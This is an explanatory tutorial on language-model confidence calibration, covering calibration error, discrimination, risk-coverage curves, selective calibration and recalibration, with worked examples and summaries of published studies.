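# Trusting a model's confidence only where it is known to be calibrated

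## What calibration means, and what it is to trust a model on a subset

When a language model answers a question, it can also give a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the answer being right, expressed in numbers, words or token probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the answers are right. Statisticians and weather forecasters studied it decades before language models existed. Even if a model is badly calibrated overall, its confidence may still deserve trust on some questions, provided that someone can tell which ones.

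Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, doesn't show which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one gives low confidence on the 10% it gets wrong, its user knows which answers to check, while the other's user has no warning. Developers rarely publish the calibration figures that would distinguish such models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

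### Calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, as are 30% of those it gives with 30% confidence. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so we can't use it alone to establish that 80% was the correct confidence for it.

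Nobody has enough answers at exactly 80% to check the definition directly, so Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort answers into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

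Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 it gives 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Because this is an average, it can be low even when one bin has a large gap. For uses where such a gap would be dangerous, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin.

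Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets won by betting that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, so a coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 0.75.

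AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged, though this may make calibration much worse. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model whose highest confidence over 10,000 answers is 0.001, which could still have a perfect AUROC.

Two invented models, each of which gets 60 of 100 questions right, show that a model can be perfect at calibration or ranking and still do badly at the other. The first gives 60% confidence on every question. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied, so its confidence doesn't help a user identify the 40 wrong answers. The second gives 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. It ranks the answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its calibration error is about 0.40, mostly because all the answers at 98%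 are wrong. The second model is still better for picking out right answers, since a user who accepted only answers above 98.5% would get all 60 right ones and no wrong ones. But the user couldn't find that threshold from the confidences alone and would first have to check some answers.

A single combined score does not solve this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.38, so the Brier score favours the first model, even though its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

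Real methods too often resemble the first of these models. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, flattens a model's probabilities by a common factor. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that it reduced calibration error by bringing average confidence closer to average accuracy, but that confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found much the same in small open models of the Qwen2.5 family. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence (after rescaling) had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. But agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how much accuracy varies from one confidence level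 to another. Stated confidence was well calibrated because it stayed close to the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 50%. The calibration figures also depended somewhat on how confidence was binned. For a third signal, which a small classifier read from the models' internal activations, the error fell from 0.050 to 0.034 with ten bins instead of fifteen.

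### Three places to read confidence from

So far "the confidence" has been a single number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe at least three ways to get it from a language model, and these can give different values.

A model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Stated confidence is the model's answer when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly confident". A model's behaviour can also indicate its confidence. It may hedge, refuse to answer, or give different answers when someone repeats the question. People who chat with a model see its words and behaviour but usually not the token probabilities.

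Stated confidence tends to be too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Stated confidence can also conflict with what the model does next. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and got 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. They then let the models either answer, scoring one point if right and minus two if wrong, or pass and score zero. Answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is at least 90% confident should never pass. The models passed 26.8% of the time on the questions where they had stated that much confidence.

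Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the opposite mismatch. They told models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored zero, with λ as high as 100. The sensible rule is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models still answered nearly every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, yet at penalties of 10 or more its choices matched the rule only 19% of the time.

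Stated confidence may track something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that answer without extended reasoning, the ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well, and they predicted correctness better than ratings on a labelled scale did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested whether a model would withdraw more answers when mistakes carried a larger penalty, whereas Kumaran tested which answers it would withdraw.

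Hedging is no safer as a guide. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained further on long written-out reasoning. Another model scored the decisiveness of their wording on graduate-level science questions from 0 to 1, and the score fell from 0.80 to 0.46 with the extra training. Confidence estimated from the model's hidden states and token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89, so the added doubt in its wording was mostly a matter of style.

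Token confidence also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text when measuring its probability. Average token confidence was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 pairings of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence was better calibrated. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the source of the confidence, the prompt and the questions.

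### Selectors, coverage and selective risk

Trusting a model on a subset means having a rule for which answers to accept. A selector is any such rule that decides before anyone checks the answer, and the trusted subset is the set of questions whose answers it accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard notation. For a question x, let g(x) be 1 if the selector accepts the model's answer and 0 if it does not. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With E for the average over questions,

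coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)].

Coverage is the share of all questions in the trusted subset, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a selector accepts 400 of its answers, 20 of which are wrong. Coverage is then 40% and selective risk is 5%, compared with an error rate of 30% without the selector. Both numbers are needed to judge a selector, because one that accepts only a single easy question can have a selective risk of zero.

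The simplest selector accepts an answer when its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the risk and the coverage, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the score doesn't have to be a true probability, since a threshold only uses the ranking. One of their image classifiers was wrong on about 6.5% of pictures. When it kept only the 79% with the highest scores, the error rate on a held-out test set was 0.9%.

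Language models answering factual questions lose more correct answers when low-confidence ones are withheld. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, towards the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 they found in published results for such questions. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Good calibration did not reduce these losses, which depend on discrimination.

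### Likely to be right, or honest about the odds

People who trust a model on only some questions can have two aims. They may want to accept the answers that are likely to be right, or they may want to accept the answers whose confidence matches how often such answers are right, even if that confidence is only 60%.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, illustrate the difference with lung cancer screening. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of developing cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably turn out right, and a selector designed to pick right answers might well accept it. But a doctor who knew the risk was 30% would plan the patient's care quite differently. The doctor needs that figure to be reliable, which is the idea behind selective calibration, meaning calibration on the accepted answers only. Yona and colleagues make a related point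 about a group of answers with a calibrated confidence of 60%. Someone who will not tolerate errors has to discard the whole group, including the right answers, but someone who wants calibrated confidence can keep all the answers and report the 60% confidence with them.

An invented model shows how far the two aims can diverge. It answers four groups of 100 questions.

| Group | Confidence | Right answers | Accept if the aim is right answers | Accept if the aim is honest confidence |
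|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95 | yes | yes |
| B | 60% | 60 | no | yes |
| C | 95% | 60 | no | no |
| D | 60% | 95 | yes | no |

Both selectors have a coverage of 50%. The one that selects for correct answers picks A and D and has a selective risk of 5%. The one that selects for calibrated confidence picks A and B and has a selective risk of 22.5%. This higher risk is not a failure, because the stated confidences already implied that error rate. But calibration alone is not enough. The model that gives 60% on every question passes the calibration test on all of them, yet its confidence is useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones.

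A threshold on the model's own confidence serves neither aim here. A 90% threshold accepts A and C, where the confidence is 95% but only 77.5% of the answers are right when the two groups are taken together. Because the confidence is the same in both groups, separating them requires other information, perhaps the kind of question or the model's past record on similar ones. The column of right answers made the sorting easy, but nobody has it for a new question. Can anyone pick out the trusted subset without it, and what would they need to know about the model and their own way of choosing?

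## How a badly calibrated model can still be reliable on some questions

A model's calibration error is an average, so a large error can mean that its confidence is somewhat off everywhere, or that it is far off on some kinds of question and accurate on others. The model's confidence can be trusted without adjustment only in the second case, and only on the kinds of question where it is accurate.

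### One confidence for two kinds of question

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of two kinds and gives 95% confidence every time.

| Kind of question | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 285 | 95% | 95% | none |
| B | 700 | 280 | 40% | 95% | 55 points |
| Both together | 1,000 | 565 | 56.5% | 95% | 38.5 points |

This model is badly overconfident overall, but its confidence is exactly calibrated on questions of kind A. Someone who knew that a question was of kind A could therefore treat the model's 95% confidence as a 95% chance that its answer was correct.

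Because the confidence is 95% on every question, a selector can't use it to find the questions where the model is calibrated, and needs other information, such as the subject. Correcting the confidence doesn't help either. The best single correction replaces every 95% with 56.5%, which reduces the overall calibration error to zero but makes the confidence 38.5 points too low on A, where it had been right, and leaves it 16.5 points too high on B.

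### Selecting for calibration

A selector that accepted only kind A would achieve selective calibration, which Fisch and colleagues define formally. For every confidence level p that occurs among the accepted answers,

P(answer is right | confidence = p, answer accepted) = p.

In the example, coverage would be 30%. The model may still answer a rejected question, as long as it withholds its confidence or flags that confidence as unreliable.

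Fisch and colleagues illustrate the definition with a population of two groups. Each case has a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which the model gives as its probability that some event will happen. Each case also has a label, 1 or 0, which the model ignores. When the label is 1, the event happens with exactly the stated probability. When the label is 0, the event's probability is higher than stated by a fixed amount Δ, capped at 1. If ξ is the share of cases with label 1, the overall calibration error is about Δ(1 − ξ). Accepting only the cases with label 1 reduces the error to zero.

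For example, with Δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0.3, events that the model gives a 50% chance happen 50% of the time under label 1, 70% of the time under label 0 and 64% of the time overall. The label is independent of the stated probability, so no threshold on that probability would separate the two parts.

Fisch and colleagues prove that for any model, any population and any required coverage, some selector reaches that coverage with a calibration error no higher than the model has without selection. This guarantee is weak because it allows the error to stay the same. The selector in their proof accepts the confidence levels with the smallest true gaps between confidence and accuracy until the coverage is high enough.

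In theory, then, selection can always match or improve on the original calibration error, but the improvement may be zero. The construction in the proof gives no improvement for kinds A and B, because there is only one confidence level and it has to accept everything. The proof also assumes that the true gaps are known, which they aren't for answers that nobody has checked.

Even when a selector can tell the two kinds apart, its calibration error also depends on the required coverage. At 30% coverage, it can accept only answers of kind A and have no calibration error. If the user requires 80%, it must also accept 500 answers of kind B, which brings the gap between confidence and accuracy back up to 34 points.

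#### How the selector learns

In practice Fisch and colleagues train the selector on examples with known outcomes. It is a small neural network that works alongside a model they leave unchanged. Its inputs are the model's confidence, the category the model predicts and several measures of how unusual the example is compared with the training data. The core of the training loss is a sum over pairs of examples i and j:

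Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)² (yⱼ − rⱼ)² g(xᵢ) g(xⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ).

Here r is the confidence, y is the outcome (1 or 0), g is the selector's score between 0 and 1, and k grows as the two examples' confidences get closer. So the loss is high when the selector accepts two examples with similar confidence and both outcomes are far from that confidence. A second term keeps the selector from rejecting everything. After training, the researchers set a threshold on the selector's score to get the coverage they want. This step needs new examples but not their outcomes.

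This loss is an upper bound on the quantity it is meant to reduce, and the two can rank groups of answers differently. For answers given with 60% confidence, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome is 0.24 if 60% of them are right, but only 0.17 if 95% are. The loss is lower for the second group, although the first is the calibrated one. Training a selector on this loss therefore partly rewards it for choosing answers that are right, as well as answers whose confidence is calibrated.

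Fisch and colleagues tested the method on lung scans and on two sets of photographs with artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur. To make the selectors hold up on unfamiliar data, they distorted the training photographs in many ways and concentrated on the distortions that gave the worst calibration. The test photographs had other types of corruption. For the scans, they varied the mix of 33 hospitals in the training data and tested on 1,337 scans from a different hospital. Averaged over coverage levels, calibration error on the accepted examples was 18 to 25% lower than with standard selectors, such as a threshold on confidence.

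One simpler selector, which rejected the most unusual-looking examples, sometimes left a higher calibration error than accepting everything. On the lung scans, a confidence threshold kept mostly patients with a very low predicted risk and rejected a disproportionate share of those who developed cancer. The trained selector accepted a more representative range of patients. The lung results varied more from run to run because there were far fewer scans than photographs. The method also requires someone to devise distortions that resemble the ways the model's inputs will change, which is easier for photographs than for many other kinds of data.

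### Selecting and correcting together

A selector can only choose among a model's existing confidences. If the model is miscalibrated on every kind of question, selection alone can't produce a calibrated subset. Zollo, Deng and colleagues therefore fit a selector and a correction at the same time in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024).

Suppose the model in the earlier example still gives 95% every time, but now gets 80% of kind A questions right and 40% of kind B, or 52% overall. Accepting only its answers to kind A questions leaves the confidence 15 points too high. Correcting the confidence without selecting questions changes every 95% to 52%, which is too low for kind A and too high for kind B. Doing both, by accepting only kind A and changing 95% to 80%, makes the confidence match the accuracy on the accepted answers.

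The order of correction and selection also matters. If the correction comes first, the confidence of 52% is 28 points too low on A and 12 points too high on B. A selector that picks the kind of question with the smallest gap will then wrongly choose B.

Zollo and colleagues prove that, for an idealised population made up of a main group and a smaller group of outliers, selecting which cases to keep and correcting the model's confidence can bring the calibration error to zero only if the two are chosen together. The correction is temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number. Selection alone fails because no subset has the right confidence to begin with, and correction alone fails because no single temperature suits both groups. Correcting first gives a compromise temperature that is wrong for each group. Selecting first rejects part of the main group, whose initial calibration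 error is larger, and keeps outliers that the correction then can't fit. Choosing both together works because it can reject the outliers and set the temperature for the main group.

For each accepted answer with corrected confidence c, the training loss includes −log c if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Another term penalizes coverage that differs from the target.

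They tested the method on image classifiers whose test data differed from the data used for fitting. One task was to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a sample of cells had received, and the other was to classify corrupted photographs. The figures below are averages over coverages from 50% to 100%, except in the first two rows, where coverage is 100%.

| Method | Calibration error, cells | Accuracy, cells | Calibration error, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
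|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction nor selection | 0.308 | 27.4% | 0.071 | 43.8% |
| Correction only | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Correction, then a confidence threshold | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Correction, then a trained selector | 0.036 | 21.9% | 0.030 | 50.7% |
| Correction and selector trained together | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

On the cell images, the correction produced most of the improvement, reducing the error from 0.308 to 0.055 before any selection. Training the two parts together was best on the photographs but slightly worse than training them in sequence on the cells. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the right temperature for the accepted images had changed between the fitting data and the test data. The theorem shows only that a perfect combination exists in one idealised population, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one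 when the data change. In a separate test where the fitting and test data did match, joint training had a lower calibration error in seven of eight comparisons than every correction used alone.

The accuracy columns show that, on real data, selection can improve either accuracy or calibration while worsening the other. A confidence threshold raised accuracy on both tasks but left calibration worse than correction alone did. On the cell images, the trained selectors improved calibration by rejecting many of the more confident answers. Those answers were also more often right, so accuracy on the answers they kept fell from 27.4% to about 22%.

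### Good overall calibration can hide opposite errors

A model can also have zero overall calibration error while its confidence is wrong on every kind of question it answers. In the original A and B example, this would happen if the model gave 56.5% confidence on all 1,000 questions. Good overall calibration is therefore not enough reason to trust a model's confidence on a particular subject.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found this pattern in language models of the time. One model's calibration error was 0.02 on five subjects combined, but it was higher on each subject alone, and 250% higher on virology. The model was overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others, so the errors cancelled when the subjects were combined. They also tested LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model from Meta, on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that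 ranges from abstract algebra to law. Its error on all subjects combined was lower than on most subjects individually. Small samples explain some of this, since a bin with few answers will show a gap between confidence and accuracy by chance, but they found the same thing on a language-inference dataset with larger samples.

Their remedy uses a second, smaller language model to work out what kind of questions a user is asking. This model reads 20 questions, without the right answers, from a "slice", meaning one subject or a mixture of several. It then predicts a curve showing what share of the answers above each confidence threshold will be right. One can use this curve to choose a threshold for the slice or correct the confidences within it.

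To train this second model, Li and colleagues built 20,000 artificial slices by mixing subjects in different proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They had the right answers for these, so they could compute the true curve for each slice and train the model to predict it. They penalized overestimates of the share of right answers five times as heavily as underestimates, because overestimates lead people to accept answers they should reject.

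The method was tested on 2,000 new mixtures of the MMLU subjects. The table compares the method with using one temperature or one curve for all subjects.

| Measure on new slices of MMLU | PaLM 2-Large | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error with no correction | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| Calibration error with one temperature for all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Calibration error with a correction for each slice | 0.053 | 0.074 |
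| Slices where a 90% accuracy target was met, one curve for all | 64% | 59% |
| Slices where a 90% accuracy target was met, one curve per slice | 85% | 89% |

For Google's PaLM 2-Large, using one temperature for every subject didn't reduce the error, while the slice-specific correction cut it by 16%. The slice-specific correction also had a higher success rate at the 90% target, but its stricter thresholds rejected more right answers. It kept 80% of PaLM 2-Large's right answers, compared with 88% for the single curve, and 39% of LLaMA-65B's, compared with 51%.

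The 20 questions came without answers, but the second model had already learned from thousands of marked answers how well the first model does in each subject. It used the 20 questions only to identify which part of that record applied. Li and colleagues also tested the method on slices of language-inference data from ten domains that they had left out of training. It met the 90% target on 74% of slices, compared with 63% for a single curve, which was a smaller advantage than on MMLU.

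These error figures are out of date, since both models are from 2023. But errors can cancel arithmetically in any model whose calibration varies by subject.

### How calibration varies with difficulty

More recent measurements show that calibration varies a lot across questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Overall, the models were modestly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. But they tended to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect and that is also common in people.

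Questions in ordinary sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a question set in which little else changes. A model is told a person's sex and that the person has reached a certain age, and it estimates the age at which they will die. It then gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from US government life tables, so they didn't need to wait for outcomes. A narrower range makes the question harder, and the range is given in the question.

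Average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues' statistical explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Confidence is therefore bound to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

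This implies that somewhere in the middle the average confidence will be about right. That alone is not enough reason to trust the model's confidence on those middling questions, because the average can match accuracy while the individual confidence levels are still wrong.

Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty and found that the rate varied greatly between models. A model that gave good estimates but the same confidence at every difficulty would have a slope of about 1, and one whose confidence fell as fast as the true probability would have a slope of zero. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, much like the invented model that always gives 95%, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five models trained to reason at length before answering and 0.48 for the other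 six.

Some of the reasoning models may have learned the life tables in training. A judge model found strong signs of specific table values in more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect persisted among answers without such signs, but these included only 45 from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low slopes of these two models are therefore weaker evidence of good self-assessment than they seem.

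### How calibration varies with subject

The other question sets in the same study show that calibration depends heavily on the combination of model and subject. The table gives average confidence, then accuracy, for three of these sets: logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, reading questions from the SAT college admission test, and true-or-false trivia.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Reading questions | True-or-false trivia |
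|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 79% / 93% | 93% / 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% / 45% | 83% / 99% | 92% / 84% |
| GPT-o3 | 82% / 97% | 76% / 98% | 83% / 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 97% | 93% / 99% | 99% / 85% |

GPT-4o was 50 points overconfident on the logic puzzles and 14 points underconfident on the reading questions. A user who adjusted its confidence upward based on the reading questions would misjudge its puzzle answers even more.

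Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 were equally accurate on the puzzles, but only Gemini's confidence was reliable there, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with GPT-o3's 0.15. On the trivia, GPT-o3 was better calibrated, with an error of 0.04 compared with Gemini's 0.15. So a trusted subset has to be identified separately for each model. The puzzle figures come from only 86 questions, enough to establish a gap of 50 points but not one of two or three.

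Results pooled across subjects can hide these differences. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, using three styles of prompt, and collected 270,900 answers with confidence rated from 0 to 10. Answers with the least stated uncertainty were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose. Godoy describes the confidence as well calibrated.

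Accuracy varied widely by subject, from 93.9% in the human sciences to 62.7% in mathematics, and from 86.2% on the national school-leaving exam to 61.4% on the entrance exam of a military engineering institute. But Godoy gives calibration only for the pooled answers. If half the most confident answers came from a subject where 98% of them were right and half from one where 84% were right, the pooled figure would be 91% and would hide the difference. The results show that confidence carries useful information across the whole exam, but not that a confident answer in mathematics is as reliable as one in history.

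In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) break down newer models' results by kind of question. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so they could not appear in training data. There were 50 each on mathematics, spatial reasoning, looking up an exact word in a well-known text, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

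| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always gave 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models did much better, and five of the fifteen did worse.

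Calibration again depended on the kind of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception. It was also severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions, and slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds.

The unknowable questions don't fit the hard-easy effect, which would lead us to expect overconfidence on them. They are about as hard as questions can be, and a human volunteer with internet access got only 28% of them right, close to chance. But the models tended to give 25% confidence, the figure for a pure guess, and were right considerably more often than that. So difficulty alone doesn't reliably show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low.

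These comparisons are rough because there are only 50 questions of each kind. An accuracy of 75% on 50 questions has a standard error of about six points, and asking a model the same questions three times does little to reduce it. A model could appear exactly calibrated on one kind of question, or miscalibrated by several points, just because of which questions ffrench-Constant happened to write.

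## Selecting answers by the model's own confidence

The simplest selector uses the model's own confidence and ignores what a question is about. It can't separate kinds A and B in the earlier example, where the model gives 95% on both, but on real questions confidence usually gives some indication of which answers are right. Selecting answers this way is called selective prediction, and it works with any score that tends to be higher for right answers, such as token probability, stated confidence or agreement among sampled answers.

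### Scores, thresholds and the risk-coverage curve

To draw the risk-coverage curve, one scores the model's answers to a sample of questions with known answers, then counts how many are accepted at each of several thresholds and how many of those are wrong. Here is an invented example in which a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
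|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 4 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 800 | 150 | 80% | 18.75% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% |

If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the risk would be about 30% in every row and the curve would be flat. If they ranked the answers perfectly, the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then rise. The area under the curve is a common summary (lower is better), but it averages over coverages that a particular user may never want.

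Comparing two selectors at different coverages can be misleading. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives far more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident 5%.

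### Chow's rule

The best point on the curve depends on what errors and refusals cost. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* is the usual reference for the rule. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a refusal costs R and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, while refusing costs R. Answering is therefore cheaper when

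p > 1 − R/E.

If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. Wang and colleagues' threshold of λ/(1 + λ) follows the same rule, because their scoring puts an error 1 + λ points below a right answer and a refusal 1 point below.

In the invented example, suppose an error carries a penalty of 4 and a refusal a penalty of 1, so an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Answers that score between 0.6 and 0.8 are worth giving, since 160 of those 200 (80%) are right, but answers between 0.4 and 0.6 aren't, since only 110 of 200 (55%) are right. A threshold of 0.6 therefore gives the lowest total penalty, 60 × 4 + 400 = 640, compared with 680 at 0.8 and 800 at 0.4. The accuracy to compare with 75% is that of the answers added by lowering the threshold, rather than that of the whole accepted set,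 which is higher (90% here).

### When the ranking is enough

That calculation used the counts of right and wrong answers but not the values of the scores. Since a threshold uses only the ranking, we could square every score, move the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64 and accept the same 400 answers. The risk-coverage curve therefore depends only on discrimination.

The cut-off in Chow's rule applies to the actual probability of being right, so calibration matters when someone applies that cut-off directly to the model's confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much this can matter. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model, answered factual questions, and Moon then asked it in a fresh chat whether each answer was correct. Moon used the probability the model gave to "correct" as its confidence score. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost three and a refusal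 earned zero, so the cut-off was 75%.

Applying this cut-off to the raw scores gave −0.887 points per question, much worse than refusing everything. Moon then used checked answers to convert the scores into probabilities. With 100 checked answers the result was −0.042, with 200 it was +0.023, and with 2,540 it was +0.036. Most of the loss came from the scale of the scores, and 200 checked answers were enough to remove it.

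Wang and colleagues also applied the rule from outside the models, using the confidence each model stated on Humanity's Last Exam without recalibrating it. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score, in points divided by 1 + λ, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question, because overconfidence let too many wrong answers through.

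### What a labelled sample can guarantee

The risks in the table above are estimated from a sample, so the true risk at the same threshold could be higher. How much higher depends on how many accepted answers someone has checked.

The simplest case is a threshold fixed in advance with no errors among the accepted answers. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 accepted answers in a row without an error would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. With 58 answers it would be 5.1%. So 59 accepted answers without an error support the claim that the error rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of less than 1% takes 299 answers without an error, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were at or above the limit, at most 5% of samples of that size would contain no errors.

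These numbers include only accepted answers. At 20% coverage, getting 59 accepted answers takes about 300 labelled questions, and getting 299 takes about 1,500.

Errors raise the requirement. One error among the accepted answers means that 93 are needed for the 5% claim, and two errors mean 124. The general calculation is called the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k errors among n accepted answers, it finds the error rate r at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A simpler alternative, the Hoeffding bound, is

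k/n + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n).

It is valid but loose when errors are rare. Even with no errors, it needs 600 accepted answers to support a 5% limit.

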